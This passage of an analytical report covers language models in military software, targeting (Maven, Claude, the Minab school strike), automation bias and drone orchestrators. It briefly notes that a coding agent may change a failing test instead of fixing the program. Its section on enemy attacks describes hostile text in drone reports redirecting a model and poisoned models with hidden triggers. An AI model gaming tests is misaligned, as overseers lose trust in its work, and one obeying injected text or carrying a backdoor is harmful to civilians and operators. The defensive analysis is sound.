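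Researchers in Australia finished such a proof in 2009 for seL4, an operating system core that keeps other programs apart. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. In a later project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Boeing put seL4 on an uncrewed helicopter. Hackers who started with control of one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls. Language models can now write many proofs of this kind, which should make the method much cheaper.

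Proving that software meets a requirement doesn't help if the requirement is wrong. Suppose engineers prove that the orchestrator's software never attacks a target whose number the commander has not approved. The commander approves target 4, a truck. The truck drives off, the list refreshes, and number 4 now belongs to a farmhouse. The drone can then attack the farmhouse without violating the requirement. Tests have the same weakness, especially when an agent writes them, because an agent that has misread a requirement will probably build the misreading into its tests. It may also change a failing test instead of fixing the program.

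A human reviewer might think of the farmhouse, given enough time. Suppose a careful reviewer can read 300 lines of code an hour for five hours a day, which is 1,500 lines. Ten agents that each write 3,000 lines a day would then need 20 reviewers. A company with two reviewers can have them read a tenth of the code carefully or skim all of it. A second model can pick out the riskiest changes for them, but it may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code.

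Reviewers are also bad at catching code designed to get past them. In 2024 a contributor hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across the Linux operating system, after spending years winning the trust of the volunteer behind it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins were taking about half a second too long. One person, or perhaps a small team, carried out that attack, but agents could try something similar on thousands of projects at once.

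### The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code

Language models can enter weapons through code, a less visible route than drone commands or lists of targets. A model could write part of a missile's guidance software and play no role when the missile flies. In February 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI coding tools for use across the department, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) issued rules for such tools that September in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026).

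The instruction covers nearly all of the department's software, including national security systems. It exempts research and prototypes until the department buys them or puts them to use. It classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. They must review the code for security holes, safety problems and subtle bugs, and test it about as rigorously as handwritten code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Each project must record the models and versions it used. Staff may not put unpublished code into AI tools that the department has not approved. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) connects this rule with officials' fear of leaks.

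These rules require engineers to justify the code, which they can do, but do not require anyone to explain the model. Much depends on which functions count as critical. For example, a change to how a map numbers its targets might be classed as a display change, and could then go through without a person's approval. The section on AI sets no limit on how much code one person may approve in a day, and urges the department to use AI to deliver software faster.

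The Pentagon has partly adopted the commercial practice of correcting software after release. The instruction calls for continuous user feedback, monitoring in service and ways to return to an earlier version. This should work well for payroll software, because staff will report errors in their pay. But a missile may sit in storage for years, and a fault that appears only in flight could escape every ground test. If engineers traced such a fault to code from a particular version of a model, the required record would help them find the other programs that version had worked on.

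## How language models help choose targets

The Pentagon requires a person to approve critical code that AI has written. Its policy also requires people to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Armies increasingly give the people who select targets decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks options for a person to decide on. The drone orchestrator's safety case also relies on a person to decide, because only the commander can notice that an approved target is the wrong building.

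### From sensor data to a strike

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how it works.

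Suppose a drone films a missile launcher beside a road. An image-recognition network detects the launcher, and Maven draws a yellow box around it on the analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. Maven shows the detection on a map alongside radar data, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven 179 data sources in 2024. An operator then selects the launcher as a target. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the operator compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors.

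None of these steps needs a language model, but Maven also has language functions, which Claude has powered under the partnership with Anthropic that Palantir announced in November 2024. These let users ask questions in ordinary English and get summaries of documents. According to a former technology chief of the project, language models can also search thousands of image detections for patterns over time and help analysts develop possible courses of action. An unnamed official said they had increased targeting speed fivefold, in addition to a tenfold increase from image recognition.

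Accounts differ on whether Claude proposes targets. Defense One reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly and mainly helps Maven's other parts work together. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts could be right if "the system" means Maven as a whole. Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the US military used language models in Iran to identify and prioritise targets. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University.

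Even a model that only summarises reports can affect which target an officer chooses. If it condenses 40 reports about a compound and leaves out the one that mentions children, the officer who reads the summary has no reason to look further.

Buildings are usually chosen as targets more slowly. In the process Defense One describes, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Specialists match weapons to the targets, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then issue the orders. By then, the information about a building's use may be years old.

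### The pace in Iran and Gaza

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS. Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States says its AI systems generated about 1,000 targets a day.

That pace did not last, and after three weeks US forces were striking between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These totals do not separate targets that software proposed from those that people had listed before the war.

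Shoker and Dorsey write that in Gaza, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000. The figures come from a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. The investigation described Lavender, a program that rated how likely people were to be militants, but nothing in it suggests that Lavender was a language model. Soldiers told the magazine that they used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently.

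*How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites Dorsey's estimate that about 90 per cent of targets were correctly identified. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been included by mistake.

### How long it takes to check

As an illustration, suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and a careful check of each takes ten minutes. The checks would then take about 167 hours a day.

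| Proposals a day | Time for each check | Total checking time | Reviewers needed, at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 340 | 10 minutes | 57 hours | 8 |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |

Suppose that 2 per cent of 1,000 daily proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch half of the errors. Ten of the 20 wrong proposals then get through each day. If a second team checked everything again and also caught half, the number would fall to five, but only if the two teams tended to miss different errors. If both teams look up a building in the same outdated database, they will miss the same errors.

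Nobody outside the military knows the error rate. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 per cent correctly. Analysts were therefore relying on a tool that made mistakes more often than they did. These figures describe image recognition two years before the war, and a mislabelled object can become a target only if people accept the label.

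Errors may also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In a 2005 study of visual attention by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. If a better model made fewer errors, the people reviewing its output might likewise catch a smaller share of them.

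### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias long predates language models. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their minds. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Giving officers a one-day course on AI could therefore increase automation bias.

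The participants were ordinary members of the public, and their AI adviser gave only a short verdict. A language model can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how such advice affects professionals. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a course on AI that covered how to judge its output critically. One group received sound advice from ChatGPT on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85 per cent on average and the second about 73 per cent.

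In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some people could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answer was right, and 15 points less accurate when its answer was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

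On these figures, a chatbot would improve people's average score if it was right more than about 38 per cent of the time. An army could truthfully report that its analysts do better with a language model, even if they have become worse at noticing its mistakes. The orchestrator's safety case depends on analysts noticing those mistakes, because its human check matters only when the model is wrong.

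Shaw and Nave also tried time limits in one experiment and payments with immediate feedback in another. Neither removed the effect, though payments and feedback improved performance. But a targeting officer seldom gets feedback and may never learn that a strike hit the wrong house.

None of the participants in these experiments was choosing targets. Soldiers have more training and more reason to be careful, but they also have superiors waiting for an answer. The experiments give good reason to expect automation bias among soldiers, but they can't be used to predict how large it will be.

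### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, a missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A provincial governor quoted in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) said the strike came at 10.45, an hour after the bombing began. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts the toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren. Defense One puts it at 175.

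The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school stood beside an Iranian base, and its building had once been part of that base. CENTCOM officers had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The building had been fenced off from the base by 2016, and satellite images had long shown separate entrances and a playground. According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. One analyst's note went unread partly because the military's computer systems did not share data, according to The Decoder. Three people told CNN that senior officers had also ignored repeated warnings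 to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that US forces had aimed at the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, specifically the launching of an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The outdated data could still have been a cause, since officers could have aimed at the building because they believed it was still military.

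The public evidence does not show that a language model chose the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They thought the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and they said Claude's role in Maven was to scan and summarise documents. Küsters and Conradie, by contrast, call it "increasingly certain" that Claude identified the school as a target within Maven. They cite only a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline begins "AI got the blame", which is weak support for such a strong claim.

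The accounts that clear AI are also inconclusive. They come mostly from unnamed people and date from March, before the investigation was complete. Officials familiar with its findings later listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on "AI-enabled systems" among the causes, according to Chennamkulath. That term could refer to Maven's maps and image recognition, without any language model. It is still unknown whether Claude summarised anything about the site, whether Maven ranked it, and how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

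Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said it had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision and he thought that principle had been obeyed. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He may still be right that a person approved the strike, since Pentagon policy requires it. But any such approval did not protect the school, so it is weak evidence that people catch errors in time.

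A language model might even have prevented the strike. An internet search would have turned up the school, Albergotti writes, and Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses. Software could run such a search on every target overnight, but somebody would have had to connect it to the right sources. A model with access to only the main database would still have labeled the building a military site.

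### Claims about precision

Supporters argue that the tools give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software his staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software can also scan video that analysts have no time to watch, and some of that video may show civilians near a target.

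People make terrible mistakes without AI, too, and unlike models, they get tired. According to Lawfare, a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and another US strike in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them.

Whether civilians benefit depends on what an army does with the time it saves. It could spend ten times as long on each target or strike ten times as many. On the first day in Iran, the United States did the latter. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that used more than 2,000 staff. This is a gain in productivity, as CSIS says, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, raised the same concern at Stanford in June: "You may have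 a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence concerns speed and staffing. The Pentagon makes a similar claim for an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the figure and that saving time is different from getting the information right.

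Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the war. This is strong evidence that bombing with AI tools still kills civilians, but it does not show whether the tools raised or lowered the toll. The count averages about 42 deaths a day, compared with a reported 300 a day during the "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq in 2003, a figure cited by Shoker and Dorsey. The difference is little evidence of an improvement, because Iraq also faced a ground invasion. The Iranian count also can't be used to calculate deaths per American strike, because Israel was bombing the country at the same time.

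A fair comparison would match similar strikes with and without AI and count the dead in the same way. The US military may be unable to make one. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Küsters and Conradie find no evidence that AI targeting reduces civilian casualties and say the available evidence suggests the opposite. Their first claim is sound, but the second is too strong because nobody has published such a comparison.

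The Pentagon has also cut the staff who could investigate. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled top commanders that year about cutting the wider programme to reduce civilian harm, and all of them wanted to keep it intact, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). He cut it anyway, and by August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of it.

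### Testing people and software together

Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing a language model alone reveals little about whether it is fit for targeting. They want states to test the whole workflow, including the data, the screen, the people who use it, the chain of command and the pace of decisions. A model that does well on written questions may still contribute to bad decisions when officers must judge thousands of outputs in seconds. They also argue that governments should have to prove, before deployment, that people using the system can still verify targets and take the precautions the law requires.

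The Minab strike supports their argument whether or not Claude was involved. Testing the model could not have revealed that an analyst's note was stuck in another computer system, or that officers under pressure would skip a check.

Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Khlaaf argues that they must then be too unreliable for decision support as well, because automation bias weakens the human check that separates the two. This argument is strong when a soldier has 20 seconds to decide, but much weaker when an analyst has an hour and can consult sources the model had no access to. Khlaaf also writes that generative AI is often only about 50 per cent accurate and is unlikely to solve tasks unlike those in its training data. That description is out of date for current models, but people can become worse at spotting a model's remaining errors as it becomes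 more accurate.

An army could run an exercise to measure how well reviewers catch errors. Staff would add known errors to the proposed targets, such as a clinic that the database lists as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch. One group would work with the language model and another without it, first at 50 targets a day and then at 1,000. Some of the errors should be in the database, so that reviewers can find them only by consulting another source.

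## Language models in drones and weapons

The danger of using a language model in military work depends largely on which part of the work it does. An officer who reads a model's summary of a compound can still check another source before anyone attacks it. But on a drone, software can turn a model's output into movement within a second, perhaps with nobody watching.

### Translating, planning and steering

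A language model can turn a spoken order into a structured command that names a drone, an action and a place. A human pilot or ordinary software then carries out the command without further input from the model.

A model used as an orchestrator plans for a group of vehicles. If a commander orders a search for a truck, the model assigns each drone a stretch of road, receives their reports and issues new tasks when one finds something.

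A vision-language-action model steers a single vehicle by turning the latest camera image and a written instruction into a movement. Developers usually start with a model that already handles text and images, then train it further on recordings of people steering robots. In RT-2, an early example from 2023, Google DeepMind divided the range of each robot arm motion into 256 steps, and the model output the number of a step as if it were a word. After the arm moved, the camera took another picture and the model ran again. A drone version could output numbers for speed, height and direction.

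Large models are slow at controlling drones. If a model takes a second to respond, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 20 metres before it gets the response. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, finds that the most capable models are too slow for many drone tasks, while smaller, faster models are not capable enough for many decisions on a real battlefield. It concludes that neither kind yet matches a human drone operator.

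### What armies have in service

Most drones that home in on targets by themselves use narrow image recognition, not language models. Michael Horowitz co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias and oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he told Schneider about a weapon that flies to an area, switches on its camera and runs each image through a classifier trained on, say, Russian tanks. The weapon attacks if the classifier finds a match and otherwise moves on to the next image.

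Ukraine has early versions of this technology because Russian jamming kept cutting the radio link between pilots and their attack drones. Some Ukrainian weapons can now cover the last kilometre without a link by using image recognition to stay on the target. Others trail a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long, which the enemy cannot jam but may cut.

Russia appears to be doing something similar. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets using a small Nvidia computer. GovAI notes that Nvidia's Jetson chips, the most widely fielded for this purpose, are in use in both Russia and China. A chip of this kind can run a small language model, but its presence in a drone doesn't show that the drone uses one. Reuters reported that in 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco displayed a combat-support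 vehicle that ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The display does not show that the vehicle is in service.

American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data, and drones need a lot of attention from their pilots. Steckler (2026) bases these findings in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* on interviews and his own service as an army aviation officer. Orchestrators and models that steer vehicles are at the prototype stage. In 2025 the US Army gave three companies $15.5 million to fit self-driving systems to infantry vehicles, which soldiers were due to evaluate in May 2026 (Army Times, 2025). There is no public evidence that any of the four countries has fielded a weapon that a language model steers to its target.

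### Who chose the target

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. If a Ukrainian pilot picks out a tank and the drone finishes the attack alone after the link fails, the drone is semi-autonomous. The same drone, possibly running identical software, is autonomous if the pilot sends it to a field to attack whatever tank it finds there.

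Neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons are new. Horowitz points out that about 40 armed forces have had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, such as the Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human order. He counts a missile that seeks out enemy radar as semi-autonomous, because the pilot believes a particular radar is there before firing. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and it cannot detect whether the radar is on a hospital roof.

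Some weapons are harder to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by people. The drone was semi-autonomous if they had marked individual targets on the map, and autonomous if they had only outlined an area to search. An outline can make an autonomous weapon much safer, for example by keeping it over open sea, but the weapon is still autonomous.

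### From order to explosion

Scout AI is a Californian company founded in 2024 to build AI for military vehicles. In February it released a film of an orchestrator called Fury running an attack on an unarmed truck from start to finish (Scout AI, 2026).

A commander entered an order in ordinary language. A model with more than 100 billion parameters drew up a plan, and the commander approved it. Fury then gave each vehicle its task, also in ordinary language. Smaller models of about 10 billion parameters, running on the ground vehicle and the drones, turned these tasks into instructions for the machinery, according to TechSpot. To control vehicles from different makers, Fury reads each one's technical documentation and writes commands in the format it accepts, leaving the original flight controls unchanged.

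The ground vehicle drove to its position and launched the drones. When one found the truck, Fury redirected the others. One drone flew into the truck and exploded, and Fury then assessed the damage. NextGenDefense adds that a second drone watched the strike from above.

Accounts differ on the human's role in the strike. Scout AI says the system kept a human operator "in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot says the strike ran without real-time human intervention. Both may be accurate. The commander approved a plan before any drone had found the truck, and could perhaps have stopped the attack later, but neither account describes anyone approving the explosion. If the order named that particular truck, the drone was semi-autonomous. If the order was to destroy any enemy vehicle in the area, Fury or one of the smaller models selected the target, even though the commander had approved the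 plan. Accounts also differ on the number of ground vehicles, with Scout AI mentioning one and NextGenDefense several.

The film is good evidence that the parts can work together on real hardware, but almost no evidence that they do so reliably. By the formula for clean trials, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, and a company chooses which films to release. Scout AI estimated that Fury needed at least another year of development. A TechCrunch report excerpted by OODA Loop described logistics as the first use, with autonomous weapons to follow soon. The company has arranged for an outside firm, Edge Case Research, to validate Fury's safety case for the army's infantry vehicles. That is more than most AI developers do, but a safety case for driving supplies across a training area would not cover a drone carrying explosives.

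### The Pentagon's contest

The US military wants an orchestrator of this kind because it expects to have more drones than people to fly them. Ukrainian units typically use one operator per drone, and American commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. One earlier American trial had about a dozen boats carry out very simple manoeuvres, and another used flight patterns set in advance.

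In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) called for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into "machine execution" across vehicles of any make. Companies had less than two weeks to apply, and would then be eliminated if they failed any of a series of short, increasingly difficult stages. The general in charge, Frank Donovan, said that the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". An operator could understand the plan on the screen, but nobody could have that kind of understanding of the model that wrote it.

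The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month competition in five phases, with the later ones covering how to find targets and finally attack them. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they wanted generative AI only to translate commands, not to control the drones.

OpenAI accepted roughly that limit. Its technology would translate voice commands into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or decide on targets, according to two people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly working on the whole project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google submitted a successful proposal, then withdrew in February after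 an internal ethics review. Anthropic also applied, during its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

No results are public. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

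Restricting a model to translating the commander's orders reduces risk. The output is short. Ordinary code can check it against a fixed list, and the commander can see it on a map before anything takes off. But every later part of the system relies on the translation, so a mistake in it can lead to an attack on the wrong place, even if the model never has "targeting authority".

### One misheard word

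Suppose the commander of the five drones says, "Red Five, hit the truck at the ford," meaning a shallow river crossing. Because of engine noise, the speech recogniser transcribes "ford" as "fort". The map shows an old fort two kilometres away, so the language model outputs a valid command: Red Five, attack, truck, fort. The planner finds a safe route there, and the image-recognition network correctly labels a builder's vehicle in the courtyard as a truck. The commander, who expected to see a truck on the screen, approves the target. Before releasing the weapon, the software confirms that the target is a truck, that it is at the location in the command and that the commander has approved it.

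The only error was in the speech recognition. Every later step worked properly on a wrong input, and the final checks compared the truck with the recorded order instead of the spoken one. Showing the fort on a map before take-off might have been an easy way to catch the error.

Mistakes can enter at the other steps too. The model may transcribe the words correctly but misinterpret which truck the commander means if there are two at the ford. Boulanin warns that planning may produce subgoals the commander never intended, such as crossing into enemy territory, which could escalate a conflict. An orchestrator might plan such a crossing because the far bank gives a camera drone a better view.

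Pictures of enemy vehicles in smoke or poor light are scarce, so developers may train recognition systems on artificial ones. Boulanin, citing Cummings and others, notes that specialists disagree about whether this helps. A weapon that uses a language model to talk to people might fail to recognise a surrender in a language or accent it handles badly. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), models asked to mark targets in drone images, most of them artificial, often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. The test did not measure how accurate the models would be in a real weapon.

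Engineers can make a first estimate of the combined risk by multiplying the success rates of the steps. If speech, intent, plan, recognition and release each go right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, all five go right in 0.99^5, or about 95 per cent, of missions. About one mission in 20 would then be faulty, or ten a day for a force that gives 200 orders a day. To reduce this to one in 1,000, each step would have to go right 99.98 per cent of the time, or fail once in 5,000. Judging by Ameri and colleagues' tests, even 99 per cent is generous for speech and intent.

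Real errors cluster, because noise, smoke and haste affect several steps at once. If each of five steps fails 1 per cent of the time, the share of faulty missions can be anything from 1 per cent, if all the errors fall on the same missions, to 5 per cent, if no two ever coincide. Clustering can thus lower the overall share of faulty missions while making faults much more common in bad conditions. Suppose nine missions in ten take place in good conditions, where each step fails 0.5 per cent of the time, and the tenth takes place in smoke and jamming, where each step fails 5.5 per cent of the time. Each step still fails 1 per cent of the time on average, but about one mission in 40 is faulty in good conditions and about one in four in bad ones. The commander, who has to catch these errors, also has the worst picture on the screen in bad conditions.

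### Limits that the model cannot override

Engineers can place a small conventional program between the model and the autopilot, an arrangement known as run-time assurance. The program passes on a command from the model only if the command stays within fixed limits.

A boundary on the map is the simplest example. The program has to act before the drone reaches the line. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. Half a second of delay adds 10 metres, and an error in the position reading might add 5. So at 65 metres from the line, the program overrides the model and either brakes or flies a route home that engineers checked in advance.

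A program that filters a language model's commands can be short enough for engineers to prove that it never passes a forbidden one, whatever the model outputs. Unlike the model's test results, the proof still holds if the model is replaced.

| Limit | What the program compares | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The drone's position with a boundary | The target inside the boundary is the wrong one |
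| Time | The clock with a start and an end | Civilians arrive during the permitted hours |
| Target type | The recognition network's label with a permitted list | The network labels a bus "truck" |
| Weapon release | The target with the one a person approved | The person approved a wrong target |

Limits on area and time are the firmest, because the program checks them against instruments and a clock. A limit on target type is weaker, though it looks just as strict in a specification, because the program relies on a label from an opaque network. In the example of the ford, a boundary drawn tightly around the river crossing would have kept Red Five away from the fort, but one around the whole valley would not have. A boundary also depends on accurate information. At Minab, anyone who had drawn one around the Iranian base using the outdated data would have included the school.

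Something separate from the model has to enforce the limits. Scout AI says that Fury itself enforces limits on timing, priorities and "operational authorities". If a language model does the enforcing, a single fault can make it both break a limit and fail to enforce it. Because Fury does not change each vehicle's flight controls, any boundary already programmed into them should still apply. A safety case would need to show that it does, and that a similar barrier prevents the model from setting off the explosive outside its limits.

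### What an enemy can do

The safety case also has to support the claim that an enemy cannot induce failures, and several kinds of attack threaten it.

Jamming is the most common attack on drones in Ukraine. It can cut the link that carries video to the commander and a stop order back to the drone. An enemy can also send false satellite-navigation signals, so the boundary program may still place the drone inside the line after it has crossed. Checking the satellite position against cameras and motion sensors makes this deception harder.

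Armies used inflatable tanks as decoys long before AI. Neural networks can also be fooled by patterns that would not fool a person. A pattern that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same network.

Hostile instructions are a problem specific to language models. A conventional program keeps its commands separate from the data it processes. A language model receives the commander's order, the drones' reports and any other text it encounters as one long input, and training only makes it more likely to follow the commander's order over instructions elsewhere in that input. An enemy who gets text into the input may be able to redirect the model. Engineers can require a digital signature on every order so that the system rejects forged ones, but this does not protect against hostile text inside a genuine report. The release program is safer if it accepts approvals only over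 a separate channel that the model cannot write to.

An enemy may also tamper with a model before an army buys it. Boulanin notes that developers train these models largely on data from the internet, where anyone can plant material. A poisoned model might work normally until a particular phrase or image appeared, and tests that left out the trigger would find nothing wrong. A drone maker cannot retrain the best models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic on military data or load them onto an aircraft, because those companies keep the weights secret. The best models with downloadable weights come from China, and GovAI warns that using Chinese products could bring unacceptable vulnerabilities. An army could not rule out a hidden trigger even if it had the weights.

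### When the radio link fails

Developers of these systems argue that war is too varied for scripts. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* says earlier autonomous vehicles followed elaborate if-then-else flowcharts and got stuck when something happened that their programmers had not foreseen. A commander can tell Scout AI's Fury to "find the red vehicle", and it works out where to look, sends scouts and finds a way round obstacles. Collin Otis, Scout AI's technology chief, compares the company's work to training soldiers, who arrive with a general education and then learn a job.

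Boulanin, who is mostly concerned with the risks, agrees that the need to plan for every situation in advance has long held back autonomous machines, and that generative AI could change this. The ability to handle unplanned situations matters most where jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, because the operator then cannot tell it what to do when it meets a blocked road.

Adaptability makes a drone harder to test. Engineers cannot list every workaround a language model might produce, as they can list every branch of a flowchart, yet those workarounds are the reason for buying the model. Tight limits make the drone safer by ruling out most workarounds, including some useful ones.

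Memory also limits which models a drone can carry. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, and one with 10 billion takes up about 20. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts these figures to 50 and 5 gigabytes, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. Small drones can carry only the smaller kind. GovAI expects that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years, and will take longer to become fast and dependable enough to be useful in combat. Until then, an army that wants the most capable model has to reach it over a link that the enemy can jam.

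Horowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right about the limits of language models in autonomous weapons. He says these limits are one reason the Pentagon "isn't doing it right now and wasn't talking about doing it", and he can hardly imagine such a weapon passing the department's own review. He finds it useful to distinguish between models in a data centre and models on the weapon. An autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so a model that works only over a link cannot run it.

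His statement about weapons in service is well supported. His statement about the Pentagon's plans is harder to reconcile with its orchestrator contest, whose later phases extend to attacks, unless an orchestrator counts as command software and not as part of the weapon. Fury shows how hard it can be to separate the two. A large model running in a data centre could write "destroy the truck at the fort" and lose contact, and a small model or a plain image classifier on the drone could do the rest. The large model's instruction would then have determined what the weapon hit, even though the model never ran on it.

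Horowitz is less worried about rogue swarms than about senior leaders who trust their screens too much, because armed forces have strong reasons to reject weapons that don't work. Those reasons are strong when a weapon might turn on the soldiers using it, but weaker when a drone performs well against tanks and occasionally hits a builder's truck, since the people it harms have no say in buying it. He also argues that if a machine hits the intended target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old, and a human remains accountable, the ethical case against it is not very persuasive. That may be so, but showing that the machine is more reliable requires comparing the two in the same conditions, and he says himself that it is hard to work out how to test language models for such uses. Cummings wants AI weapons tested on physical ranges for much the same reason, and Steckler wants the Pentagon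 to modernise its testing instead of cutting it.

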